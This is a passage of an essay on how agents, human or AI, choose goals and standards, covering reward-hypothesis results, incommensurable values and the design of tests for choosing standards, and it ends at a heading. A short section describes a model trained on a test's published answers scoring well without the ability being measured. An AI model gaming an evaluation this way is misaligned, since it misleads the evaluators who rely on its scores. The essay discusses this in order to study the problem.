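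Gershman also allows a mixture of the two rules, because people sometimes go back to things they are good at. If the agent gives equal weight to value and expected prediction error, the learnable goal scores 0.63 at first and the mastered one about 0.41. Once the agent has learned the learnable goal, that goal's score falls to about 0.37, so the agent returns to the one it mastered earlier until something new comes along.

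A good rule for choosing goals, in Gershman's view, should do five things:

- lead the agent to pursue a broad range of goals, without cycling through the same few
- widen that range efficiently, by favouring goals the agent can achieve now and moving on soon after it has achieved them
- reuse calculations that the agent already needs for pursuing goals
- be hard to satisfy through self-deception
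- work regardless of awkward design choices, such as whether the description of a situation includes the agent's hunger.

The example illustrates the first two criteria. The rule meets the third because an agent that learns by trial and error already calculates prediction errors. An agent that deceived itself by declaring everything wonderful would soon expect everything to be wonderful, and its surprises would disappear. It could keep its errors large by learning slowly, but it would then earn less reward, which counts against it under the mixed rule. Gershman asserts that the rule meets the fifth criterion but gives no argument.

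Some findings about people fit the model. People tend to prefer tasks on which they are improving. In a gambling experiment, recent prediction errors strongly predicted how happy people said they were. Many people also prefer a series of rising payments to a falling one, even when the rising series pays less in total. Gershman presents these findings as consistent with the model, since the researchers who gathered the evidence weren't testing it.

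A less attractive prediction is that agents will avoid finding out that they have been too optimistic, because the surprise would be unpleasant. People at risk of Huntington's disease, for example, tend to underestimate their risk and avoid genetic testing. This may support the model as an account of human psychology, but the same avoidance would be a serious defect in an adviser. A hospital adviser who chose investigations this way would look for departments that were better than their reputation and ignore a department that everyone wrongly believed was safe.

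The bigger difficulty is that the agent doesn't know the true values. It estimates the learnable goal and the unreachable goal at 0.20 each, so its estimates alone give it no reason to prefer one to the other. If it knew that the learnable goal was worth 0.73, it could correct its estimate immediately, leaving no surprise to seek. It therefore has to predict which goals will surprise it, perhaps from its experience with similar ones. Gershman says that the framework is not yet a fully worked-out, practical algorithm, and leaves open whether it could handle a vast number of possible goals.

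### Machines that set their own goals

Engineers had already found partial answers to the prediction problem. In 2007, Oudeyer and colleagues built an agent that looked for situations in which its errors were likely to fall, and they called this decrease learning progress. Such an agent soon gives up on television static, which never becomes predictable, whereas an agent that looked for large errors could watch it indefinitely. Later researchers applied this idea to skills, so that an agent practises whatever it is getting better at. In our example, after a few attempts the agent would have improved on the learnable goal but not on the unreachable one.

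Colas and colleagues surveyed this work in 2022 under the name "autotelic agents", from the Greek for "self" and "goal". An early example, by Schembri and colleagues in 2007, had several specialists and a selector that chose which one acted. During a "childhood" phase, the selector was rewarded based on the prediction errors of the specialist it picked, so it gave practice to the specialists likely to improve.

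Unlike much of this work, Gershman's proposal counts only pleasant surprises. An agent that finds every large error interesting may spend a lot of time in situations that turn out worse than it expected. The closest system to Gershman's is Positive Error Bias, which Parker and Sheppard published in 2025. It favours actions that it expects to turn out better than predicted, but it doesn't choose goals.

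Language models have made it easier to generate goals. Voyager, which Wang, Xie and colleagues built in 2023, plays Minecraft, a computer game in which players can gather materials and build more or less what they like. A language model proposes each new task based on what Voyager has already achieved. Its developers told the model to discover as many different things as possible, so Voyager picked its own tasks to serve an aim that people had given it.

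*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) makes the much bolder claim that AI cannot go on making discoveries beyond what people know unless it is open-ended. The paper calls a system open-ended if an observer finds its products both novel and learnable. This means that the products keep surprising the observer, but studying the earlier ones makes the later ones easier to understand.

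The AI-assisted breakthroughs in mathematics complicate the claim, because they show that a system can go beyond what people know by working on a problem that people posed. Mathematicians have many such problems, which could take machines some time to work through. The claim is more persuasive for fields without a list of famous open questions, or once the list runs out. It also doesn't follow that an open-ended system must choose its own goals, since people could keep supplying them.

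### Are most new goals worthless?

One objection to this view is that inventing goals is easy. A computer could produce thousands a minute for the hospital's adviser, such as sorting the complaint letters by handwriting. Many of these would be new and learnable but not worth pursuing. Gershman's rule would favour the handwriting project if the adviser was bad at it and could improve quickly. Research on people has also paid little attention to whether a goal is worth pursuing. Abdulla (2016) collects more than a dozen definitions of problem finding, and only one, by Runco and Vega, specifies that the tasks should be worthwhile.

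The drawing experiment doesn't remove the worry either. The critics' ratings for originality and overall value were highly correlated (0.90). When Csikszentmihalyi and Getzels separated the two statistically, problem finding before drawing had a correlation of 0.67 with originality but −0.50 with what remained of overall value. They thought the negative figure might be little more than rating error. They also acknowledged that people in most periods of history had valued originality less, so the same way of working might not have impressed earlier critics.

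One reply is that pursuing a useless goal can be useful practice. The child who follows the spiral earns no stickers but may improve in balance and self-knowledge, and nobody can say in advance which skills will matter later. This is a good defence of play, but it works best when practice takes few resources and somebody else is looking after the necessities, as parents do for children and developers do for an agent in a simulated world. Hospital managers with a full waiting room don't have the freedom to pursue useless goals for practice.

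Simon's story suggests a better reply, that the value of a surprise depends on what the surprised person already knows. He points out that the officials' behaviour would have looked perfectly natural to him if he hadn't known economics. Because he knew the leading theory, something that surprised him was likely to be a problem for economists in general. Gershman's agent compares results only with its own estimates, so if it started as a beginner, it would be surprised by things every expert already knows. An agent that started with an expert's knowledge would waste less time on these, but it might still be surprised by trivial things that experts have no theory about, such as the handwriting on complaint letters.

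*OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) tries to build in a sense of what matters by using a language model to pick, from the tasks an agent could learn, those that people would probably find interesting. Agents trained this way did better than agents that relied on learning progress alone. This is a sensible way to filter out tasks that are learnable but uninteresting. But it makes human taste, as learned by the language model, the standard for new goals, and the most original goals may not fit that taste.

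Csikszentmihalyi came to think that people could not avoid relying on such taste. In his later theory, a "field" of experts decides which new work is valuable, and there is no fact about creativity beyond their judgment. He denied that nineteenth-century experts were simply mistaken to prefer academic painters to the Impressionists, even though later experts laughed at them for it.

This may be acceptable for painting but is harder to accept for a hospital. If an adviser proposed a new problem, such as why elderly patients so often return within a week of going home, the experts might dismiss it as uninteresting. They would be wrong if solving it would save many lives. People can sometimes find out whether it does by working on the problem anyway and counting the results, so a machine that invents goals has a chance to show that it chose better than the experts.

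## Whether choosing a standard is just optimising a higher one

Counting the lives that a project saves is a good way to check whether someone chose the right problem, but it judges the choice by a further standard. An adviser who tells a hospital to track deaths instead of waiting times must also have some reason, perhaps that tracking deaths will do patients more good. If so, the adviser has predicted the results of two options and picked the one that scores better on a criterion, which is what people do when they optimise a given standard. According to the reduction argument, anyone who chooses between standards does so by some criterion, so choosing a standard is always optimising a higher one.

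If the argument works, people who think that intelligence is success at given goals can treat choosing a standard as one more goal. Those who think intelligence includes something else will need an example other than choosing a standard.

### Rewriting an agent that picks its own goal

Gershman grants that an agent that decides for itself what will earn a reward can always be rewritten as an ordinary agent with a fixed reward and a larger set of states. Such an agent may therefore only look like a counterexample to the view that choosing a standard is just optimising a higher one.

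Suppose a delivery robot moves between a ward and a storeroom. It can give itself the goal of being in either room, and it earns 1 point for each step it spends in the room it has chosen. The reward for being in the ward therefore seems to change whenever the robot changes its mind. The rewriting removes this appearance by treating the goal as part of the robot's situation:

| Room | Goal | Reward |
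|---|---|---|
| Ward | Ward | 1 |
| Ward | Storeroom | 0 |
| Storeroom | Ward | 0 |
| Storeroom | Storeroom | 1 |

The two rooms and two goals combine into four states, and the rewards in the table never change. Choosing a goal is now an action that moves the robot from one row to another, just as rolling through the door does.

Suppose the robot is in the ward, can change its goal instantly, and multiplies rewards by 0.9 for each step of delay. If it chooses the ward, it earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, which adds up to 10. If it chooses the storeroom, it earns nothing now and 1 at every later step, which is worth 9. It therefore chooses the ward and stays there. Its engineers could make it more useful by raising the last reward in the table to 2. Choosing the storeroom would then be worth 18, so the robot would go there. In both cases the robot picks its own goal, but the engineers' table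 determines which one.

Gershman's rule favours goals that will turn out better than the agent expects. It needs a bigger table because the state must also include the agent's expectations. In general, the description of the agent's situation can include anything the agent consults when it chooses. Even hunger, which seems to belong to the agent, can count as part of the environment.

### When one number can express a goal

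The rewriting relies on the reward hypothesis, the idea that one can describe any goal as maximising a single number. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what has to be true of a goal for the hypothesis to hold. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, where a history is everything that an agent observes and does, and between gambles on histories. They prove that a reward that depends only on the agent's latest experience can express these preferences if, and only if, they meet five conditions:

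- Completeness: given any two histories, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. It cannot simply have no view.
- Transitivity: an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Independence: an agent that prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin toss for an apple or some chocolate to the same toss for a banana or some chocolate.
- Continuity: if the agent ranks an apple above a banana and a banana above chocolate, some gamble between the apple and the chocolate is exactly as good as the banana.
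- Temporal indifference: putting the same experience before two histories multiplies the strength of the agent's preference between them by a factor from 0 to 1, which depends only on that experience.

Economists' standard theory of rational choice already includes all of these except temporal indifference, which Bowling and colleagues added. Suppose an agent prefers a quiet night to a busy one by 10 points. If an hour of paperwork comes first, and the factor for that hour is 0.9, the preference shrinks to 9 points. A different factor could shrink the preference to zero but could not reverse it. Temporal indifference therefore excludes goals for which earlier events change which later outcome is better.

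Some goals that look sensible violate the other conditions. A manager who would not trade any safety for any amount of speed violates continuity. To that manager, a gamble with even a one-in-a-billion chance of a less safe result is worse than a slow result that is certain to be safe, so no gamble is exactly as good as the slow result.

A limit on expected spending can violate independence. Suppose managers want to treat as many patients as possible while keeping expected spending within the budget. Plan A treats 100 patients and spends exactly the budget, while plan B treats 130 but overspends by £1 million, so they prefer A. Then they learn that a coin toss will decide whether they carry out their chosen plan or an emergency plan that treats 80 patients and underspends by £1 million. Choosing A now means treating 90 patients on average, while choosing B means treating 105 and is expected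 to meet the budget exactly, so they switch to B. The theorem only describes which goals a reward can express, not which goals people ought to have, so it doesn't show that the managers are confused, even though the coin toss changes nothing about A or B.

### Tasks that need a memory

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, had already found tasks that no Markov reward can capture. A Markov reward depends on the present situation and action but not on what came before. One of their examples has two situations and two actions, and the task is to use each action in exactly one situation.

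A hospital would face this problem if it wanted to try a new staff rota on one of two wards, no matter which, and compare the results. Suppose a scheduling system deals with the wards in turn. Its reward is *a* for keeping the old rota on the first ward and *b* for introducing the new one, and *c* and *d* for the same choices on the second. The acceptable plans earn *a* + *d* and *b* + *c*, while the unacceptable ones, which treat both wards alike, earn *a* + *c* and *b* + *d*. Each pair of totals adds up to *a* + *b* + *c* + *d*, so the acceptable plans cannot both earn more than both of the unacceptable ones, whatever the four numbers are.

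The engineers could solve this by having the system remember what it did on the first ward and rewarding it for doing something different on the second. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) has a simpler case, a robot that should bring coffee only if someone asked for it earlier. Once the robot's state records whether someone asked, an ordinary reward works. Bowling and colleagues show that if the reward may depend on the whole history, a goal no longer has to satisfy temporal indifference. The reward for each event is then how much that event improves the history so far, though an agent with limited memory might be unable to calculate this.

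These results count more against one way of writing down goals than against the reduction argument. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) lists several ways of specifying goals that can express more than a Markov reward can, including strict orders of priority and limits that the agent must respect. An agent that follows a strict order of priority is still trying to meet a standard that someone gave it, even though it isn't maximising a single number.

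A result about combining goals causes more trouble. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, imagines an agent that values both work and play. A step of play is worth 0.5 and a step of work 0.3, but the value of play halves with each step of delay, while the value of work falls by only 10%. The agent adds up both values for each plan:

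| Plan | Total value |
|---|---|
| Play for ever | 1.00 |
| Work for ever | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work for ever | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work for ever | 3.18 |

The agent plays today and plans to start work tomorrow. But tomorrow it faces the same table, so it plays again and ends up following the worst of the four plans. Pitis proves that a Markov reward cannot in general combine goals with different discount rates while keeping the agent's plans consistent.

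The solution is again a little memory, this time one number for each goal. After a step of play, the agent gives play a weight of 0.5 and work a weight of 0.9. Working from now on is then worth 2.70, and playing once more before working is worth 2.68, so the agent starts working. However, this does not settle how quickly the combined agent should discount the future, which Pitis calls a normative question and leaves open. So even when two goals can be combined into one, they may not determine what the combined standard should be.

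### Almost any behaviour maximises something

One reply to the reduction argument is that it is true but trivial. Suppose an adviser always recommends whichever measure comes first in the alphabet, and so prefers complaints to deaths and deaths to waits. This adviser maximises a reward of 1 for picking the alphabetically first measure and −1 for picking any other. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) shows how to construct such a reward for any fixed rule of behaviour that depends only on the present situation. A careful adviser who studies the evidence also maximises some reward, so maximising a reward cannot be what makes one adviser better at choosing than the other.

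Defenders of the reduction can answer that a goal should be defined by results. Bowling and colleagues also dislike defining goals by behaviour, because intelligence would then involve little more than carrying out instructions the goal already contained. If an adviser's real goal is to keep patients alive, we can predict that the adviser will drop a measure that stops tracking survival. This makes the reduction informative, but no longer true by definition. Its defenders would have to show that a particular person or machine has a stable goal that explains its choices of standard, and the alphabetical adviser may not have one.

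The charge of triviality supports the case for studying the choice of standards separately, because it shows that "optimising" can cover very different abilities. But it also weakens an argument that some supporters of separate study use. They cannot dismiss a machine's choice as "only optimising" when the same description fits a person who refuses on principle to make a false promise.

### Standards that nobody chose

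Another difficulty is that the argument can be repeated. If the adviser chose deaths rather than waits as the standard for the good of patients, we can ask what criterion the adviser used to choose the good of patients. The same question applies to any answer. No finite mind can hold an endless series of criteria, so the series either circles back on itself or stops at a standard the chooser did not choose.

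In machines, it is usually easy to see where the chain of higher standards stops. The delivery robot's choices depend on a table its engineers wrote. Some systems learn their own measure of error, but Gershman points out that developers typically tie this measure to an outside test of performance, so that the system can't improve its score just by changing the measure.

People don't choose their starting points either. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) notes that if the reward hypothesis holds for humans, evolution shaped their reward signals over millions of years, and it isn't obvious on what basis the body generates them. Parents and teachers then add their own standards long before a child can assess them.

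The regress therefore supports the view that intelligence works on goals it did not supply. It counts against the idea that people choose without given standards as much as against the idea that machines do. Anyone who objects that a machine's ends ultimately came from elsewhere has to explain why this matters when it is also true of people. One clear difference is that engineers chose the machine's starting point and may have had their own interests in mind, whereas evolution has no interests. This is a good reason to ask who controls a machine's ends, but it doesn't show that the machine reasons badly about them.

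A follower of Kant would deny that the series of higher standards has to end in one that is simply given, since rational agents can give themselves a law through reason. Others might accept that aims justify one another in a circle, since managers who test their aims against one another, as Richardson recommends, don't need an aim that justifies all the rest. But testing aims this way doesn't obviously require a human being.

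### Choices without a common scale

The reduction also assumes that some criterion can always rank the options. The philosopher Ruth Chang doubts this. *The Possibility of Parity* (Chang, 2002) asks whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative. Each seems better in some respects, and neither seems better overall. *Parity of Value* (2007), a blog post about Chang's work, sets out an argument that they weren't equally creative either. If both scored 90 for creativity, a slightly more creative Mozart would score 91 and beat Michelangelo. Yet people who can't rank the original pair usually still can't rank them after such a small improvement.

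Some philosophers reply that one of the two is more creative but we don't know which. Others think the comparison is vague or impossible. Chang argues that the two can be comparable even if neither is better and they aren't equal, and calls this relation being "on a par". For example, a hospital might have to choose between using a donation to save more emergency patients and using it to make dying patients more comfortable. If the two uses are on a par, finding that the emergency project would save one more life than expected would not necessarily settle the choice.

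If Chang is right that some options are neither better than, worse than nor equal to each other, then giving each option a number cannot capture how they compare, because one number is always higher than, lower than or equal to another. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) argue in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* that a reward function can therefore encode only goals that exclude such cases, since the completeness condition requires every pair to be ranked or treated as equal. Chang argues in *Parity, interval value, and choice* that replacing each number with a range doesn't help either.

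Keeping several separate scores might not be enough. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that agents built to optimise several objectives at once are structurally unable to recognise when options have no common measure. Separate scores can show that one plan is better for safety and another for speed, but they show the same thing when the trade-off is easy, as when a tiny loss of speed brings a huge gain in safety.

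A defender of the reduction could retreat to the weaker claim that an agent can follow a given standard without maximising one number. Suppose the agent has several complete scoring rules and counts one option as better only if all the rules agree. The improved Mozart then beats the real one under every rule, but beats Michelangelo only under some. When the rules disagree, however, the standard does not determine how the agent chooses.

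Parity therefore supports the view that not all choosing is optimising, but it gives people no advantage over machines, since people also have to pick an option without a ranking. It also limits what skill at choosing could mean in these cases, because nobody can be good at picking the better option when neither is better. Some people may still be better at recognising such cases.

The philosopher L. A. Paul has written about choices that change the person who makes them. Gershman uses Paul's work to distinguish choosing a new goal from choosing a new way to reach an old one. An animal that moves to another patch of fruit trees still wants fruit, but having a baby can radically change what a person finds rewarding. Before the birth, a woman might score life without children 8 and life as a parent 5. Afterwards she might score them 3 and 9. She would therefore prefer the life she had, whether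 or not she had the baby.

The rewriting adds "is a parent" to the state and compares the 8 she would give her life without children with the 9 she would give her life as a parent, but those numbers come from different scales. Abel and Ho point out that very different sets of numbers can represent the same preferences. If we halve the mother's scores to 1.5 and 4.5, she still prefers being a parent by the same proportion, but the comparison becomes 8 against 4.5, which favours not having children. We can't tell which scale to use from her preferences before and after the birth. Gershman's agent avoids the problem because its designer gave it one rule for judging every goal, but people facing such a choice may have no such rule. The example therefore supports those who think that judging ends involves more than calculation, unless the woman has some further aim, such as an interesting life,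 that she would accept both before and after the birth.

### Playing chess and designing a game

Even if choosing a standard always amounted to optimising a higher one, it could still differ in practice from meeting a standard. If the choice of goal is rewritten as optimisation, an agent with 1,000 possible situations and 1,000 possible goals has a million combined states. Once it has settled on a goal, it needs to plan over only 1,000, though Gershman notes that it may then persist with a bad goal.

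How someone states a goal can matter too. Abel and Ho give the example of a person who wants to eat out less. Cooking at home more often is nearly the same goal, but it is easier to plan for, because the person can think of one dish instead of all the restaurants to avoid. Restating the goal this way takes some insight, although it hardly changes which behaviour counts as success.

Chess players know the rules and learn the result at the end of every game. A program can play against itself millions of times and use the results to improve. Someone designing a new board game might be trying to maximise players' enjoyment, and so is in a sense optimising too. But the designer has to imagine how people will play under rules nobody has tried, and whether they will still enjoy the game after playing it a hundred times. Changing one rule may ruin the strategy that made the game interesting, and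 finding out takes real players and a lot of time. The reduction argument doesn't settle whether a strong chess player would be good at designing games, because both activities require foresight, or would design games that only strong chess players enjoy.

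## What a test of choosing standards has to assume

We would need experiments to learn whether strong chess players design good games, and whether AI systems that are good at meeting standards are also good at choosing them. An experimenter testing the AI systems would have to score the standards each one chose. Scoring them requires a view about what makes one standard better than another, so the experimenter must first choose a standard for judging the systems' choices.

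### Two advisers and two kinds of loss

Suppose a hospital can judge its emergency department by waiting times, deaths or complaints. A tester works out how much good the staff could do for patients if they pursued each measure as well as possible, giving illustrative scores of 60 points for waiting times, 90 for deaths and 70 for complaints. Adviser A chooses waiting times and achieves 95% of what is attainable with that measure, while Adviser B chooses deaths and achieves 75%.

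| | Adviser A | Adviser B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard chosen | Waits | Deaths |
| Best attainable value | 60 | 90 |
| Value achieved | 57 | 67.5 |
| Choice loss | 30 | 0 |
| Execution loss | 3 | 22.5 |

Choice loss is the value an adviser loses by choosing a worse standard than the best one available. A could have chosen the deaths standard, worth up to 90, but chose the waits standard, worth up to 60. Execution loss is the value an adviser loses by not meeting the chosen standard as fully as possible. The two losses add up to the total shortfall from 90, which is 33 points for A and 22.5 for B.

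B therefore does more good. But if a benchmark set waiting times as the standard and both advisers worked as well as before, A would score 95% and B 75%, and nobody would learn from this that A chooses standards badly.

If another tester swaps the values, giving 90 to waits and 60 to deaths, the ranking reverses. The advisers make the same choices and work just as well as before, but A now achieves 85.5 and B only 45. A's choice loss falls to zero and B's rises to 30.

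Some reasons for swapping the values are factual. For example, the hospital's records will show whether the department treats mostly sprains and almost nobody dies there. Other reasons are not factual, such as a different view of how many hours of pain must be prevented to justify losing a year of life.

But the testers may not need to settle such disagreements. B beats A whenever the attainable value for deaths is at least 27% higher than for waits, because 0.95 divided by 0.75 is about 1.27. Testers with quite different values could agree that the difference is at least that large. A cautious test would include only choices that have the same best answer under every reasonable set of values, but that would exclude most of the hard ones.

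The two losses are also difficult to separate in practice. Deaths may be harder to reduce than waits, so B's 75% could reflect more skill than A's 95%. To find out, the tester could give them both the same fixed tasks and have one team carry out both advisers' choices.

Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* defines "ideal proxy loss", a quantity similar to choice loss, as the best value anyone could achieve by pursuing what really matters, minus the value achieved by maximising a proxy. If the department could do 100 points of good by pursuing everything that matters, even the deaths measure would have an ideal proxy loss of 10, although its choice loss is zero because no better measure is available. Neth also compares the proxy with doing nothing. If the department does 50 points of good today, fully pursuing the waits measure would still be an improvement of 10.

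Finding out what really matters can take a lot of resources, and Neth shows that it is worthwhile only if those resources are worth no more than the ideal proxy loss. An adviser who quickly picks a decent measure may therefore be choosing well, and a test that counted only the final choice would not show this.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, draw a similar distinction for trained AI systems. The objective may fail to capture what the developers want, and the system may fail to satisfy the objective. They argue that in practice both failures always occur to some extent.

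### What would make the scores meaningful

Psychologists faced the same difficulty when they tried to measure traits that nobody can observe directly, such as anxiety. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) explained how to proceed when no outside criterion is good enough to check a test against. They warned that researchers would otherwise face the "infinite frustration" of relating each criterion to a more ultimate one, a regress that also arises in the reduction argument.

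Their answer was construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability its designers say it measures. Researchers judge it from a pattern of results. If a test measures anxiety, its scores should rise with friends' ratings of tenseness and with how much people's palms sweat when told they have failed an exam, but should have little to do with social class. In AI, *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) found some evidence of construct validity for only about half of 445 benchmarks.

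For the gap between meeting and choosing standards to be a meaningful measure, the scores for choosing would have to satisfy four conditions:

- A system gets similar scores when the tester repeats the test with fresh cases.
- Independent judges largely agree about which choices are better.
- The scores differ from those on ordinary tests.
- They predict something that ordinary scores miss, such as whether the projects a system recommends turn out well.

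The cases also need to cover the whole ability. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) distinguishes evaluations that do this from those that cover only a part that is easy to measure. A test of only choices between proxies would not cover the whole ability.

A test of choosing standards has to differ from other tests because a test can fail by correlating too highly with tests of something else, as Campbell and Fiske (1959) point out in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. Their classic case is a test of social intelligence that the psychologist R. L. Thorndike examined in 1936. Scores for recognising people's mental states correlated 0.47 with vocabulary, but only 0.31 and 0.23 with two other parts of the social test, on humour and remembering names and faces. The results gave no reason to think that social intelligence was a separate ability.

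A test of choosing standards could fail in the same way. If the systems with the best mathematics scores were always the best at choosing standards too, the test would have no separate ability to measure.

A difference in scores can also come from how the tests are marked. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong et al., 2026) compared how 53 models ranked on dozens of benchmarks. Among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, how similarly two benchmarks ranked the models depended more on whether they shared a scoring format than on whether they were supposed to measure the same thing. So if a language model marked the test of choosing and a fixed answer key marked the mathematics test, the scores might diverge for that reason alone. Campbell and Fiske's remedy is to measure each ability in at least two ways.

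Showing that an ability is distinct is separate from showing that measuring it improves predictions. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) found that four benchmarks based on paid work did not form a factor of their own, yet three factors predicted models' scores on them slightly better than a single general index did. The same was true of the eight other benchmarks, and the advantage reversed with a different kind of statistical model. Zhu could only predict one benchmark from others. A test of choosing standards would be more convincing if it predicted results outside of tests.

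### How far expert judges agree

The condition that judges agree is the easiest to examine, because machine learning researchers have tested something similar on themselves. The organisers of NeurIPS, a leading conference in the field, have twice sent about a tenth of the submitted papers to two independent committees. Cortes and Lawrence ran the first experiment in 2014 and analyse it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues ran a larger one in 2021 and report it in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023).

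| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Papers with different decisions | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Difference expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |
| Correlation between committees' average scores | 0.55 | 0.59 |

The committees did better than chance, but a rerun would have replaced about half of the accepted papers. Some of these disagreements were mild. The 2021 disagreement rate falls from 23% to 16% if near misses, such as a borderline acceptance and a rejection, count as agreement.

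The reviewers were judging finished papers against published criteria, which is easier than choosing a problem before anyone knows the results. They agreed less about which papers mattered most. In 2014 they voted on whether each paper might have a major impact, and the correlation between committees was only 0.27. In 2021 one committee selected 29 papers for special presentation and the other selected 25, but only three papers were on both lists. Both comparisons slightly exaggerate the drop in agreement, because a yes-or-no vote is a crude measure and it is hard to agree on a very short list. Co-authors also disagreed roughly a third of the time about which of their joint papers was better.

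Cortes and Lawrence adjusted the scores for how harsh or generous each reviewer was, then attributed half of the remaining variation to opinions particular to individual reviewers. These opinions need not be mistakes, since one reviewer may care more about rigour and another about originality, much as the two testers valued waits and deaths differently.

This makes human verdicts hard to use as an answer key. If a test gave a system a point each time it matched the decision of one of the 2021 committees, the other committee would have scored 77%. A system that rejected every paper would have scored about the same, because each committee accepted only about 23% of papers.

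Scores are more informative than decisions, but disagreement between committees limits them too. Even a system that knew exactly how good each paper was, in the respects on which reviewers share a view, could expect a correlation with one committee's scores no higher than the square root of the correlation between committees. That is √0.55, or about 0.74, for the 2014 scores and √0.27, or about 0.52, for the impact votes, so a perfect judge would look mediocre. Averaging over more committees helps, but for two such averages to correlate at 0.9, each would need eight committees for the scores and 25 for the impact votes.

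Later studies examined ICLR, another large machine learning conference. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) estimated from public reviews that two committees would have disagreed on 20–25% of papers between 2017 and 2025, with no clear trend. The method somewhat overstated agreement when Huang checked it against the 2021 experiment. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) simulated decisions from the first-round ratings for the 2027 conference. In the simulation, fresh reviewers accepted only 47% of the papers that had been accepted the first time, compared with 32% if they had chosen at random.

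### Agreement and accuracy

A tester might let the judges talk to improve their agreement. Arbuzov and colleagues found that ICLR reviewers' scores moved much closer together after authors replied and reviewers discussed the papers. But when they simulated these changes without adding new information about the papers, the accepted list got worse. Real discussions can correct mistakes, so the simulation doesn't show that talking is harmful. At NeurIPS in 2021, however, discussion hardly increased agreement between two separate committees, whose scores had a correlation of 0.575 before it and 0.586 after.

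Replacing people with machines could also raise agreement. *APRES* (2026) reports that committees of language models can be much more consistent than human ones. The models may be detecting quality more reliably, or they may share biases. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that accept papers according to how many references they contain, and so would agree perfectly but judge the papers wrongly.

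Cortes and Lawrence checked the reviewers' judgments against citation counts seven years later. Among accepted papers, citations had almost no correlation with quality scores (0.05) and a weak one with the impact votes (0.16). Among the rejected papers they could trace, the correlation with quality scores was 0.22. Citations are a rough proxy, and looking only at accepted papers makes a correlation harder to find. Still, Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the reviewers were better at spotting weak papers than at picking out strong ones. If people judge other choices in the same way, their verdicts could be more useful in a test of avoiding bad standards than in a test of finding the best one.

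Fallible judges can still be a good place to start. Cronbach and Meehl point out that people first judged temperature by touch. They came to trust thermometers partly because the readings roughly matched what they felt, and partly because different observers got the same reading and samples of a substance always melted at nearly the same temperature. Eventually people trusted the thermometer over their own skin. Intelligence tests followed a similar path. Psychologists first valued Alfred Binet's scale because it tended to agree with schoolteachers, and later used it to overrule them.

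A test of choosing standards could at first be scored against expert verdicts. If high scorers' choices repeatedly led to better results than the experts' own, people would have reason to trust the test over the experts' verdicts. This would be easiest to show for proxies and would take longer for research problems. For final ends, there is no fixed point, like a melting point, to check a test against, so two testers who weigh pain and length of life differently could each keep using their own test indefinitely.

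### When the test becomes a target

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. For example, many emergency visits to English hospitals ended just before the four-hour target.

Neth studies when this does real harm, using a model of people who care equally about two things, happiness (*x*) and beauty (*y*). Resources are limited, so 2^*x* + 2^*y* cannot exceed 20, and neither amount can fall below zero. The best result is about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. If people can measure only happiness and maximize it, they end up with about 4.25 of it and no beauty. That is a disaster if they started with 3 of each, a total of 6, but a slight improvement if they started with 2 of each, a total of 4.

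In Neth's model, maximising the proxy always drives everything it leaves out to the lowest possible level. Whether people end up worse off than before depends on how much the neglected things matter and how much of them people started with. The results concern only the long run, so they don't show how soon the harm would start. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, find that the outcome also depends on how likely the proxy and the goal are to differ by an extreme amount. Maier and colleagues argue that there must be a limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose AI, since nobody can locate the breaking point in advance.

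A test of choosing standards is especially vulnerable to training on its published answers. Suppose the tester publishes hundreds of cases with the preferred choices, and developers train a model on them. The model may learn that the preferred measure is usually the number of deaths rather than waiting times, and score very well by recommending that measure. It is then meeting a standard that the tester chose. Training on a published mathematics exam also inflates scores, but a mathematics exam isn't meant to show what a system would do without an answer key to aim at, as a test of choosing standards is.

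A good score after training could still be evidence that a model can choose standards if what it learned carried over to new cases. To check this, the tester could ask how to judge the department that treats mostly sprains, where counting deaths would reveal almost nothing. A model that still recommended counting deaths would have learned the answer key but little about hospitals.

Neth considers several ways of limiting the damage, including changing the proxy when it starts to fail, using several proxies at once, and stopping as soon as things get worse. A tester could likewise keep replacing the test cases, but noticing that the old ones have stopped working requires a way of judging choices that doesn't depend on the test. Several proxies can also all miss the same thing if nobody can measure it.

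The most promising defence is to ask about choices whose results are not yet known, and mark the answers when the results arrive. Developers cannot train a model on the outcome of an experiment that nobody has run. But such a test would favour questions that can be settled quickly, and the tester would still have to decide which results to count.

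## What tests of research judgement have found

People have tested this kind of choice most directly in research, particularly machine learning research. A small experiment may take only minutes, so a tester can ask a system to choose first and then find out whether it chose well. Testers generally call this ability research taste, but they define it differently. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the ability to judge and propose ideas with potential for long-term impact. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) defines it as picking interesting problems, designing experiments and interpreting results, but its test leaves out picking problems.

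Any test of choosing needs a standard for the right answer, and the tests also differ in which standard they use. Depending on the test, the better choice is the one that researchers later cited more, that experts preferred, that other researchers went on to make, or that worked.

### Later citations

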